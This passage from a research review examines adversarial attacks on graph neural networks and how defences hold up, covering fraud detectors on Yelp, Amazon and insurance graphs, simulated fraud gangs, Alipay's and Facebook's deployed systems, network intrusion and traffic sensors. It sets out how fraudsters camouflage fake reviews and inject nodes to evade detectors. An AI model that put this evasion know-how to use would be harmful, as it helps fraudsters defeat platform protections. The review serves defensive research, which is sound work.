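| Citeseer | 72.7% / 75.3% | 69.5% / 73.4% | 69.2% / 72.4% |
| Polblogs | 87.8% / 88.8% | 84.7% / 87.6% | 84.4% / 86.6% |
| Pubmed | 87.2% / 88.6% | 84.9% / 87.2% | 84.6% / 86.3% |

This test is only partly adaptive, though it is better than most papers offer. The attack comes after the generator has produced its nodes, so the generator presumably learned from a clean graph, whereas RGDM is meant to cope with a graph that has already been attacked. A fully adaptive attacker would choose changes that made the generator produce misleading nodes, which would require tracing the effect of those changes through the generator's training and sampling. Wang and colleagues note that their attack does not differentiate through the whole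 sampling process.

The results also suggest that stronger attacks exist. RGDM's advantage over SG-GSR was larger under both adaptive attacks than under the standard one, although attacks aimed at RGDM's weak points should normally reduce it. The advantage shrank on all four graphs once the gradients passed through link selection, and passing them through more of the generator might shrink it further. Both adaptive attacks use a single budget and a version of Metattack, rather than the range of algorithms and losses that Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues state that their tests do not establish immunity to arbitrary adaptive attacks.

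Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GPROMPTSHIELD*, protect pre-trained GNNs that are adapted to new tasks with prompts. The defender keeps the GNN fixed and learns only the prompt, a set of numbers to add to the node features. One of their two methods gives separate prompts to nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few links or with neighbours unlike themselves. The other trains an MLP on the features alone and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels.

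Song and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one by an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. However, they tested GPromptShield on ready-made graphs from the 2022 unit test, which contains 2,700. They used graphs made to defeat SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. These attacks were adaptive against those four defences, but they are transfer attacks against GPromptShield, which did not exist when they were made.

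With five labelled nodes per class and one of the two pre-trained GNNs, the method with extra labels scored between 63% and 67% on all eight sets of attacked graphs. Four of these sets were versions of Citeseer, and in another experiment the same method scored only 59.7% on the clean Citeseer graph. The two experiments may have used different data, but the attacks cannot have been a demanding test of this method. An attacker who knew about the method might alter the features to mislead the MLP, or add links that pass the similarity checks used for the prompts. Song and colleagues tested neither attack.

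### Attackers with less knowledge

One objection to adaptive tests is that real attackers seldom know a model's weights, data and defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept this and agree that transfer attacks are also relevant to security. They give attackers' likely lack of knowledge as one reason why publishing their attacks does little harm.

A worst-case test is meant to measure a defence regardless of who attacks it. The result of a transfer test, by contrast, depends partly on what the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and it can change once the attacker learns more. A model that withstands the strongest available attacks is also less likely to have weaknesses that a less informed attacker could find.

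Attackers may not need full knowledge of a defence. Chen and colleagues defeated similarity filters knowing only that defenders might use them, and EvA needs only a model's outputs, though a great many of them. Simple filters are especially vulnerable, given that a first attack on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

The objection does limit what a bad result means, because a defence that fails against an adaptive attacker may still stop one who knows nothing about it. GNNGuard lost much of its reported robustness in the 2022 study, but it did far better in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, where the attacks did not take the defence into account.

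## Simulated attacks on fraud detectors

Fraud detection is a good test for these defences because fraudsters have a financial motive and already do much of what the attacks above require. Someone who opens ten accounts and posts fake reviews from them adds nodes, links and features to a graph, whether or not they know that a GNN will process it. Most of the evidence still comes from simulations that add invented fraud to real data.

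### How fraud detectors use graphs

A fraud detector classifies each node as fraudulent or honest. The nodes may be reviews, accounts, transactions or insurance claims, and a link usually means that two nodes share something, such as an author or a device. Links help the detector because fraudsters with the same goal tend to connect with each other.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) built the Yelp and Amazon fraud graphs in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*. Later studies have reused these graphs, including to test the verifier GNNEV. The Yelp nodes are reviews of hotels and restaurants, and 14.5% are fraudulent. The Amazon nodes are users who reviewed musical instruments, and 9.5% are fraudulent.

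Neither graph's labels are based on proven fraud. A Yelp review counts as fraudulent if Yelp's filter caught it. An Amazon user counts as fraudulent if less than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as honest if more than 80% were. A fake review good enough to get past Yelp's filter is therefore labelled honest in both training and testing, so the Yelp graph can't be used to measure how well a detector handles the best camouflage.

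Every assumption behind the defences is doubtful in fraud detection. Fraudsters write the reviews from which their node features are derived. They can also post ordinary reviews, which link them to honest nodes and lower homophily. New accounts are easy to create, so the attack budget may be large, and a supposedly clean reference graph may contain past fraud that nobody noticed. Fraudsters can also learn about the defence. In *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out that professional spammers can study published papers, websites that explain how detectors work, and labelled spam that review sites have released.

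### A detector built for camouflage

Dou, Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of camouflage. In feature camouflage, the fraudster makes a node look honest, for example by adding special characters to a fake review or generating its text with a language model. In relation camouflage, the fraudster links the node to many honest ones. Either can hide the signs of fraud when a GNN averages over the neighbourhood.

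They looked for both in the two graphs by measuring how similar linked nodes are:

| Graph | What linked nodes share | Similarity of features | Similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Author | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Yelp | Product and month | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Yelp | Product and star rating | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Amazon | A reviewed product | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Amazon | A star rating given within one week | 0.64 | 0.04 |
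| Amazon | Very similar review texts | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The paper defines label similarity as the share of links whose ends have the same label, but the table almost certainly shows something else. On Yelp, where 14.5% of reviews are fraudulent, two random reviews would have the same label about 75% of the time. Elsewhere, the paper explains the figure of 0.05 as the share of a fraudulent review's neighbours that are also fraudulent, which makes more sense. If links were unrelated to fraud, that share would be about 14.5% on Yelp and 9.5% on Amazon. Four of the six kinds of link are below these levels, so fraudulent nodes are heterophilous on those links.

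Links between fake and honest reviews need not be deliberate. A fake review of a busy hotel will appear in the same month as many honest ones, whatever its author does. Either way, a filter like Jaccard-GCN or GNNGuard would have difficulty separating these links from the rest, because feature similarity on Yelp hardly differs between links that connect fraud to fraud and links that connect fraud to honest reviews.

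Dou, Liu and colleagues' detector, CARE-GNN, replaces this fixed measure of similarity with one that it learns from labels. A small neural network gives each node a fraud score s, computed from the node's own representation h, and the distance between two nodes is the difference between their scores:

$$D(v,u)=\big|\,s(h_v)-s(h_u)\,\big|$$

For each kind of link, CARE-GNN keeps only the closest fraction p of a node's neighbours. p starts at 0.5. After each round of training, it rises by 0.02 if the average distance to the chosen neighbours has not grown since the last round, and falls by 0.02 otherwise. The adjustment stops once the increases and decreases over ten rounds nearly cancel out. Only fraudulent training nodes influence p, because missing a fraudster does more harm than wrongly suspecting an honest user. The detector then averages the remaining neighbours separately for each kind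 of link and combines the averages, weighting each by its value of p.

CARE-GNN copes with relation camouflage only while the features, or something the network has learned from them, still distinguish the fraudster. Suppose a fake review has a score of 0.9 and its six neighbours score 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average of all six is 0.37, which looks fairly honest. With p at 0.5, CARE-GNN keeps the three neighbours whose scores are closest to the review's, and their average is 0.6. But if the fraudster rewrites the review so that it scores 0.1, the three closest neighbours are those with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The filter then discards the accomplices, and the remaining neighbours make the review look honest.

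The original experiments measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fraudulent node above a random honest one, so guessing scores 50%. With 40% of the nodes used for training, CARE-GNN reached 75.7% on Yelp and 89.7% on Amazon. An ordinary GCN reached 52.5% and 74.3%, and GraphConsis, a detector that selects neighbours by fixed similarity, reached 62.1% and 85.5%. On Amazon, the fraud scores alone did about as well as the complete model, so the links added little.

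Later measurements cast doubt on CARE-GNN's advantage over ordinary GNNs. GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, scored 54.0% on Yelp in the 2020 comparison, where every model had one layer and the same settings. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) gave GraphSAGE two layers, tuned it and measured 84.6% on nearly the same graph, compared with 82.4% for CARE-GNN. GraphSAGE also beat CARE-GNN on their other two fraud graphs. The two studies split the data differently, but that is unlikely to explain GraphSAGE's 30-point improvement on Yelp.

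Neither comparison involved an attacker. The tests included whatever camouflage was already in the data, and no fraudster could respond to the new detector.

### Fake reviews in a product graph

To test SG-GSR, the defence that learns from links it selects within the attacked graph, In and colleagues simulated such fraud on two graphs of Amazon products. Garden has 7,902 products and 19,383 links, and Pet has 8,664 products and 69,603 links. In each graph, 100 fraudsters review randomly chosen products, with each fraudster reviewing 100 products in Garden and 200 in Pet. Every fake review copies the text of a random existing review, so it reads like a genuine one but is usually about a different product.

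The model's task is to predict each product's category, and nobody tries to find the fraudsters. The simulation therefore measures how much fake reviews disturb an ordinary classifier. These are some of the results:

| Model | Garden, clean | Garden, fraud | Pet, clean | Pet, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 86.0% | 81.8% | 87.3% | 80.6% |
| SLAPS | 79.3% | 74.6% | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| RSGNN | 81.8% | 76.3% | 81.6% | 74.2% |
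| STABLE | 84.3% | 81.0% | 87.9% | 80.8% |
| ELASTIC | 88.4% | 82.9% | 88.9% | 81.3% |
| SG-GSR | 88.3% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 81.9% |

SG-GSR was the most accurate under fraud on both graphs, but only by 0.4 and 0.6 points over ELASTIC, which changes the message-passing rule. It lost more accuracy than SuperGAT, an undefended model, dropping 5.0 points against 4.2 on Garden and 7.5 against 6.7 on Pet. It still finished ahead of SuperGAT because it was more accurate before the fraud. RSGNN and SLAPS, which did well against Metattack on Cora, finished well below SuperGAT, so a shop that had chosen either for protection would have been worse off than with SuperGAT, with or without fraudsters.

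SLAPS ignores the original links, so its whole loss of 4.7 points on Garden must come from the copied text. The other models lost similar amounts, which suggests that the fake links may have had little effect.

That is surprising given how many links the fraudsters could have created. An account that reviews 100 products connects

$$\binom{100}{2}=4{,}950$$

pairs of them. Four such accounts would create more links than the clean graph contains. A hundred would create 495,000, or about 491,000 after removing duplicates, which is 25 times the number of genuine links. An average product would then have five genuine neighbours and 124 random ones. In Pet, where each account connects 19,900 pairs, the total would be about 1.9 million, or 28 times the number of genuine links.

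A GNN that averaged over such neighbourhoods would probably lose far more than four points, unless it had learned to rely on each product's own features, so the attacked graphs may contain only some of these links. When describing the simulation, In and colleagues do not give a rule for turning shared reviewers into links, and the number of fake links depends heavily on that rule. If two products needed two reviewers in common, for example, the fraudsters alone would create only about 3,800 links in Garden, equal to 20% of the genuine ones. The same 10,000 fake reviews could therefore be a moderate attack or an overwhelming one, which makes it hard to tell from the results how many fake links a defence can tolerate.

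The simulated fraudsters also choose products and copy text at random, whereas a real seller would want to move a particular product into a particular category or raise its rating. The experiment is closer to the random feature noise that In and colleagues use in their other tests than to an attack with a specific goal.

### When fraud also corrupts the labels

A shop's category labels may come from a model that uses reviews and links. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In, Yoon et al., 2025) argues that errors in one part of such data spread to the others. Fake reviews persuade customers to buy unrelated products, the purchases create misleading links, and an automatic labelling system that uses both the reviews and the links then assigns wrong categories. Under these conditions no part of the data is clean, including the labels that SG-GSR relies on.

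The new simulation has 100 fraudsters who write only ten reviews each. It uses Garden and Auto, a graph of car products. To imitate automatic labelling, In and colleagues kept five hand-labelled products per category and used a GCN trained on the corrupted graph to label the rest of the training data. The test labels stayed correct.

SG-GSR fell from 88.1% to 80.2% on Garden and from 78.3% to 62.0% on Auto. The loss on Garden was 8 points, compared with 5 in the earlier simulation, even though this one used only a tenth as many fake reviews. A thousand reviews can reach at most about an eighth of Garden's products, and they create at most 4,500 links if every shared reviewer counts. Most of the extra damage therefore probably came from the wrong labels. The labelling GCN had only five examples per category to learn from, so many of its mistakes may be unrelated to fraud.

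In and colleagues also propose a defence, DA-GNN, that models this chain of errors. It estimates the clean links, the clean labels and the source of the noise together, and trains these estimates to reproduce the corrupted data. DA-GNN clearly beat other methods on artificial data built to follow the same chain. On Cora with half the nodes corrupted, it reached 69.7%, compared with 66.4% for Pro-GNN and 64.3% for SG-GSR. In the fraud simulation, it did not beat SG-GSR at predicting categories. The two tied on Garden at 80.2%, and DA-GNN was slightly behind on Auto, with 61.4%.

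### Gangs that hide their own fraud

Choi and colleagues simulated fraudsters trying to make a detector classify their existing fraudulent nodes as honest. They used three graphs. The first links news articles that the same Twitter users shared, and its fraudulent nodes are fake stories. The second is a graph of Yelp reviews. The third contains 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, of which 1,264 are fraudulent. Experts at the company defined the links between claims.

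They grouped the fraudulent nodes into gangs. A gang might be the fake stories that one user shared, or the fake reviews of one restaurant in one month. For the insurance graph, the company's experts guided the grouping. In the test data, gangs average about 12 fake stories, five fake reviews or six false claims.

Choi and colleagues' attack, MonTi, adds new nodes around a gang after the detector has been trained. A neural network generates the features and links of all the new nodes together, so that the nodes can reinforce one another. The attacker knows the graph and some of the labels but has no access to the detector, so the attacker trains the attack on a surrogate model. Choi and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but it still assumes the attacker knows a lot about the graph. A fraudster can read Yelp's reviews but is unlikely to have an insurer's complete file of claims.

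The budget grows with a gang's surroundings. Let B be the number of nodes in the gang and its immediate neighbourhood, and B̄ the average of B over all gangs. The attacker may add

$$\Delta=\max\big(\text{round}(\rho\cdot\min(B,\bar B)),\,1\big)$$

nodes, where ρ is 5% for the news and Yelp graphs and 20% for insurance. The number of links per new node may not exceed, on average, the average degree of the gang's nodes or a set fraction of the average degree in the whole graph, whichever is smaller. For a Yelp gang with B = 400, this allows 20 new reviews with up to 84 links each.

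On average, the attacker could add 52 nodes and 2,356 links to the news graph, 25 nodes and 2,120 links to Yelp, and 19 nodes and 130 links to the insurance graph. These changes are tiny relative to the whole graphs; on Yelp, the budget is less than 0.06% of the nodes and links. But the Yelp budget is large relative to the gang, since the attacker adds about five new reviews for every fake one they want to hide. How large the budget seems therefore depends on whether it is judged against a global or a local limit.

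The attacked models included ordinary GNNs and three fraud detectors: CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA. Like CARE-GNN, PC-GNN learns which neighbours to use. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels and puts unlabelled nodes, including new ones, in a separate group. The table gives the share of the gangs' nodes that each detector misclassified as honest.

| Graph | Detector | No attack | Attack trained on a GCN | Attack trained on the same type of detector |
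|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| News | PC-GNN | 55.6% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| News | GAGA | 21.7% | 41.3% | 46.9% |
| Yelp | CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 55.6% | 31.9% |
| Yelp | PC-GNN | 59.1% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Yelp | GAGA | 28.0% | 29.6% | 37.7% |
| Insurance | CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 18.6% | 26.8% |
| Insurance | PC-GNN | 16.2% | 19.8% | 20.6% |
| Insurance | GAGA | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.0% |

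The detectors that filter neighbours by similarity failed badly on the news graph, even though the attacker had trained only on a GCN. GAGA was more robust there and on Yelp, probably because an attacker can't give a new node a trusted label. On the insurance graph, however, GAGA was the most vulnerable of the three. Choi and colleagues suggest that the insurance graph was harder to attack overall because its features are discrete, which limits how finely an attacker can adjust a new node.

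On Yelp, the attack trained on a GCN did much more damage to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN than the one trained on a detector of the same type. An attacker who knows more should be able to do at least as much damage, so the lower figures reflect a poor attack. If Choi and colleagues had tested only attacks trained on matching models, CARE-GNN would have looked almost immune.

Under attack, large gangs were much harder to catch than small ones. The attack raised CARE-GNN's misses from 48.0% to 58.7% for news gangs with at most ten nodes in their surroundings, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those with more than 1,000. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs pose a special threat, but the budget rule gives the small gangs one new node and the large ones at least 50, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of budget.

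The error rate on all other test nodes changed by less than 0.1 points, so a company that monitored its detector's overall accuracy would see nothing unusual.

The weakest part of the simulation is that MonTi lets the attacker choose links freely, after merging the different kinds of link into one. On Yelp, a new review connects to every review of the same restaurant from the same month, and its author cannot pick 84 convenient neighbours from that set. MonTi also lets the attacker set each continuous feature to any value within the range found in the data, though a real review might not be able to produce the resulting combination of values.

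An experiment with simpler attacks gives some idea of how much this matters. CARE-GNN missed 88.8% of the gangs' stories under the full attack, 78.2% when the new nodes in the news graph copied their features from existing nodes, and 79.6% when they had random links and optimised features. GAGA's misses rose only from 21.7% to 25.7% with copied features, but reached 39.3% with random links and optimised features. CARE-GNN is vulnerable even to fairly crude attacks, while optimised features account for most of the threat to GAGA.

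Choi and colleagues tested no dedicated defence. They suggest adapting methods such as GNNGuard to recognise groups that work together, and training detectors against simulated gangs. The results for CARE-GNN give some reason to doubt that another similarity filter would be enough, since MonTi creates new nodes that pass such a filter.

### Counting money instead of nodes

Misclassification rates treat all fraud as equally harmful. Dou, Ma and colleagues argue that a spammer cares about a product's revenue and that reviews from trusted accounts influence it most. Using earlier marketing research on Yelp, they estimate a business's revenue, relative to a baseline of 1, as

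$$f(v)=1+0.035\,(\bar r_v-\bar r)+0.036\,\bar r_v^{\text{elite}}$$

where r̄ᵥ is the business's average rating, r̄ is the average over all businesses, and the last term uses only ratings from "elite" accounts, which Yelp recognises for frequent, high-quality reviews. If spam raises the average rating by half a star and the elite average by a full star, revenue rises by 0.0175 + 0.036, or about 5% of the baseline.

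When Dou, Ma and colleagues ran a mixture of attacks on Yelp data, four of five detectors could catch 80% of the spam while barely reducing its effect on revenue, so catching most spam isn't enough to make a detector good. The detectors caught the many reviews from new accounts but missed the few from elite accounts. Human moderators can check only the most suspicious reviews, so a spammer might also post obvious spam to keep them busy.

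Nash-Detect, their method, treats the problem as a game between a spammer and a defender. The spammer has five attacks. Four use elite accounts, and the other posts one review from each of many new accounts. The defender has five detectors, none of them a GNN, and removes the 1% of reviews that a weighted combination of their scores ranks as most suspicious. If p is the spammer's mix of attacks, q the defender's weights, and PE(v) the revenue that business v gains from spam the defender misses, the game is

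$$\min_q\ \max_p\ \sum_{v}\max\{0,\ \text{PE}(v;p,q)\}$$

The algorithm runs the game for 50 rounds. After each round, the spammer shifts towards attacks that earned more, and the defender shifts towards detectors that would have caught the costliest misses. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Single detectors did poorly. Only Fraudar, which looks for groups of accounts and products with unusually many reviews between them, did much against elite accounts. On one Yelp dataset, it cut the effect of an attack designed to avoid a different type of detector from about 4.9 to 1.4. The effect stayed at 4.9 when the attack was designed to avoid dense groups, but also when the spammer picked elite accounts at random, so evading Fraudar took no special knowledge. The attack with new accounts never had an effect above 0.6 against any detector.

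When the test included new accounts, Nash-Detect limited the effect of spam better than any single detector on two of three datasets. Fraudar did better on the third, where more of the spammer's accounts had over 100 reviews and so formed dense groups that were easy to find. The equilibrium protects only against mixtures of the five attacks in the game, as Dou, Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The spammer in the game also gets elite accounts for free. A spammer who had to buy them or build them up over months might find some of these attacks unprofitable.

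Researchers testing GNN defences usually measure an attacker's budget by the number of links or nodes changed. This treats all links the same, even though a link from a new account costs almost nothing and may achieve little, while one from a trusted account is expensive and valuable. A shop could set a more meaningful budget by estimating how many trusted accounts a fraudster could afford.

### Which assumptions survive

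Some fraud involves no fake data. *PromoGuardian* (2025) studies the abuse of promotions on e-commerce platforms, where ordinary customers carry out legitimate transactions for their own purposes. The two main types, stocking up and cashback abuse, follow different patterns but are always intertwined. The features are accurate, so the assumption of clean features holds, but this does little to help the defender. If people who commit different types of abuse are linked, a similarity filter might also cut the links that would expose them.

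The table shows whether each of the five assumptions holds in each setting. It notes where the answer follows from the simulation's design, because real fraudsters might behave differently.

| Setting | Clean features | Homophily | Limited budget | Clean reference graph | Attacker unaware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews on Yelp | Fails: fraudsters write the text | Fails for most links of fraudulent reviews, but holds for links by author | Weakens: new accounts are cheap, trusted ones scarce | Weakens: labels depend on Yelp's filter | Fails: papers and labelled spam are public |
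| Product categories (Garden, Pet, Auto) | Fails: fake reviews alter product features | Weakens: fraudsters link random products | Weakens or fails, depending on how reviews become links | Fails: training data include the fraud, and in the 2025 version wrong labels | Holds by design: fraudsters act at random |
| Fake news | Weakens: fraudsters control new nodes only | Weakens: new nodes can connect fake stories to genuine ones | Weakens: small for the graph, large for the gang | Holds by design: the attack follows training | Weakens: an attack trained on a GCN is enough |
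| Medical insurance | Weakens: false claims enter the data, but discrete features limit fine-tuning | Weakens: gangs can add links to honest claims | Probably holds best: each claim needs a plausible patient and diagnosis | Holds by design, though old fraud may be undetected | Probably holds better: claims data are private |
| Promotion abuse | Holds, but genuine transactions hide the intent | Weakens for features: linked abusers may behave differently | Unclear: ordinary customers can take part | Weakens: past abuse looks legitimate | Unclear |

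## Evidence from deployed systems and real attackers

Companies that run fraud detectors face attackers who adapt to make money, and no simulation fully reproduces their behaviour. Alipay, a Chinese payment service, and Facebook have each published a paper on a graph-based system they used against abusive accounts. Only Alipay's system is a GNN, and neither paper tests the defences described above.

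### Alipay's account detector

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection*, describe GEM, which looks for malicious accounts among those newly registered each day. The nodes of its graph are accounts and "devices", which include phone numbers and SIM identities as well as hardware. An account is linked to a device if someone used the device to sign up for the account or log in to it.

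GEM relies on two constraints that attackers cannot easily avoid. Devices are expensive, so attackers run many accounts from a few of them. Campaigns are short, so these accounts tend to be active in the same bursts. GEM adds up the values of neighbouring nodes instead of averaging them, because an average hides how many accounts share a device. The average for 200 identical accounts is the same as for two, but the sum is 100 times as large.

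GEM therefore assumes that the attacker's budget is limited by the price of devices rather than by a number of links. An attacker who could afford a separate device for every account would escape GEM, because Alipay removes accounts that share no device before it builds the graph.

Alipay rebuilds the graph every day from the previous seven days of activity. Labels take much longer because staff observe suspicious accounts for a long time before deciding which were malicious. Using these later labels, Alipay found that more than 98% of the 10,000 new accounts GEM ranked highest each day were malicious. GEM also covered 10% more accounts than the rules it replaced.

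These figures imply that GEM wrongly flagged fewer than 200 accounts a day, but they don't show how many malicious accounts it missed. Liu, Chen and colleagues withhold the ratio of malicious to normal accounts as too sensitive, and they don't report how attackers responded.

### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

Facebook's DEC system had been running for more than two years when Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) described it in *Deep Entity Classification*. It computes fixed statistics over an account's surroundings in the social graph, then passes them to an ordinary neural network and a set of decision trees. The team was also experimenting with GNNs, which seemed promising but took far more computation to train. In his 2026 survey, Bahi similarly finds that the designs at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed.

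DEC's main premise is that attackers control their own accounts but not their neighbours. A spammer can decide how many friend requests to send, but not how many their friends send. DEC uses more than 20,000 statistics about a user's neighbours, such as the average age of their accounts, and ignores the user's own features. In an earlier experiment, a model had learned to treat anyone who posted a web address as a spammer. It produced many false alarms, and spammers could evade it by putting the address inside a picture.

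This premise is weaker than assuming clean features, because DEC can tolerate false data about the account it is judging as long as most of the data about the surrounding accounts is genuine. In *SocialWatch*, Huang, Xie and colleagues at Microsoft had made a similar argument for an earlier system, calling graph features such as an account's number of links "hard to mimic".

Facebook trains DEC on about 240,000 accounts labelled by human reviewers and more than 30 million labelled by rules, user reports and other automated systems. In Facebook's checks, 90% to 95% of the automated labels were correct. The human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so Facebook retrains DEC regularly instead of updating it continuously.

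During one month of measurement, 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. Xu, Goossen and colleagues added the accounts DEC caught to those that remained, and estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without DEC. By that estimate, DEC removed about 27% of the abusive accounts that Facebook's other detectors had missed. If attackers opened new accounts to replace the ones they lost, the calculation overstates the benefit, because it counts some accounts that would not have existed without DEC.

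Before DEC, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. Xu, Goossen and colleagues had received no reports of attackers adapting to DEC since its launch, and its performance stayed stable throughout the month. They suggest that its features are too hard for attackers to manipulate. This is encouraging, but a month is short, and attackers may not have worked out which Facebook system was catching them.

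The paper also argues, without testing it, that attacks designed for DEC would be difficult. Attackers could, for example, surround an account with fake friends. If the group had no links to real users, its isolation would look suspicious, and if it had many, real users would influence the statistics. Attackers could also try to get an innocent user banned by befriending them from abusive accounts, but the victim would have to accept several requests and could appeal a ban to a human reviewer.

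### What operators can and cannot observe

As with the labels from Yelp's filter, if a company labels only the accounts it catches as fraudulent, it will record every fraudster who evades its checks as honest. Its records are then a poor guide to what its detector misses, and it may train its next detector on the same mistakes.

Facebook reduced this problem by having people label 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day, including accounts that no system had flagged. This makes its estimate of the remaining abuse much more credible than one based on detections alone. But the estimate still leaves out fake accounts that reviewers mistake for genuine ones.

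Ordinary experiments can mislead operators too. If Facebook tries a new detector on a small share of users, attackers lose little and have no reason to adapt until the full launch, when the detector starts to cost them money. The trial therefore exaggerates the detector's benefit. As a partial remedy, Facebook sometimes leaves flagged accounts active for a while to confirm that they are abusive. This measures false alarms better but lets real abusers stay active longer.

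Operators also choose what to publish. Employees wrote both papers about their own companies' systems, and a company has good reasons not to describe a detector that failed or an attack that still works, so the published record probably favours successful defences.

Neither company describes an attacker who used a model's gradients, and none of the studies discussed below documents such an attack on a deployed GNN. Incident records were not searched systematically for this report. Even if a search found no such attacks, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because operators rarely know how an attacker chose a particular link.

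### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against the attacks in research papers. They want researchers to model what an attack costs. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) add that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

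Much of the evidence comes from outside graph learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. Outsiders cannot see such a system's weights and usually cannot query it, so the paper considers blind changes to traffic more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them as research, without malice.

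The main reply is that attackers can get similar results by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients. EvA, the genetic search described earlier, uses this approach and can beat gradient attacks on graphs, although it has to run the model many times. On a platform like Facebook, the attacker might lose an account with each failed attempt.

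Attackers may not even need to experiment. In 2020, for an art project, Simon Weckert used 99 smartphones to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps with no knowledge of the service's model. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) cites the case. It does not show how a GNN would respond to the same manipulation.

The lack of recorded attacks using gradients is therefore a reason to doubt that real attackers use the algorithms in research papers. It is not a reason to trust the defences, because fraudsters already violate the homophily assumption when they link their accounts to honest ones. A better guide to the threat is what an attacker in a particular field can actually change, and three recent studies start there.

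### Added connections in computer networks

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who has taken over a computer inside a company. The graph's nodes are network endpoints, and each link is a flow, a record of one communication with features such as its duration and size. The GNN classifies the flows as harmless or malicious.

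The intruder knows that the company may use a GNN but cannot see its design, training data or predictions. They cannot edit the graph directly and can change it only through real traffic. They can send harmless or malicious traffic from the captured computer to random machines, or bring new machines into the network. They cannot remove other people's flows, and their own attack still has to work.

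These limits rule out many attacks in the literature, but an intruder can still add harmless flows, which is easy and effective. On traffic from the Menti botnet, the undefended GNN detected every malicious flow before the attack, but an average of only 2.7% when the intruder added between 1 and 20 harmless flows. This average covers five attack sizes and must exclude the case without an attack, or it would be much higher. Even a single added flow must therefore have reduced detection to 13.5% or less.

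The defence is a simple form of adversarial training. Galli and colleagues first train the GNN on clean traffic, then continue with extra copies of harmless flows moved to endpoints with very few links. This raised average detection on Menti from 2.7% to 92.6%. On clean traffic, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on one dataset and from 0.994 to 0.995 on the other.

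The gains were largest for Menti and smaller for several other kinds of attack. The training examples also closely resemble the most damaging attack, since both add harmless flows. The simulated intruder picked targets at random and did not adapt to the new detector, so the result provides little evidence of how well the detector would work against an intruder who adapts.

The type of change matters more here than the total number. Adding new machines had an effect only when there were more than 100, whereas a captured computer can send 20 extra flows with almost no effort. Large numbers of malicious flows sometimes made the intruder easier to catch. A single budget for all changes to the graph would hide these differences.

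### False readings from road sensors

Traffic forecasting models predict speeds from road sensors, which form the nodes of a graph. Zhang argues that earlier tests gave attackers too much access and measured the wrong damage. In his threat model, attackers do not know the forecasting model, can alter only a few sensors, and can observe only part of the network. They aim to affect a particular road rather than the whole city, and must send readings that look plausible.

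The fourth limit changes how researchers should measure robustness. If an attack affects only a set of target sensors S among N sensors, then

$$\text{rise in average error}=\frac{|S|}{N}\times\text{rise in error at the targets}$$

One of Zhang's datasets, from the San Francisco Bay Area, has 325 sensors, and his attacks target a stretch of road with five of them. In one test, an attack raised the forecasting error there from 1.9 to 6.1 miles per hour. If the other forecasts did not change, the average error over the whole network would rise by only 0.06 miles per hour. An operator who watched only the average would miss the attack. MonTi's attacks on fraud detectors likewise barely changed the overall error rate.

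A stronger attack imitates a real traffic jam. It keeps the false readings consistent with nearby sensors and changes them smoothly over time, but sets no fixed limit on their size. The table gives the error in miles per hour on the target road in the Bay Area, for an attacker with full knowledge of the model and any defence. The first kind of adversarial training uses small changes to the readings, and the second uses the imitation jam.

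| Forecasting model | No defence | Trained on small changes | Trained on imitation jams | With Zhang's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| STGCN | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| DCRNN | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| STTN | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STAGGCN | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |

Training on small changes hardly helped four of the five models, although it halved the error for STTN. Zhang's detector, VetTraffic, flags readings that are inconsistent with neighbouring sensors or change in an unnatural way, and marks them as unreliable for the forecasting model. It improved on the best adversarial training in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

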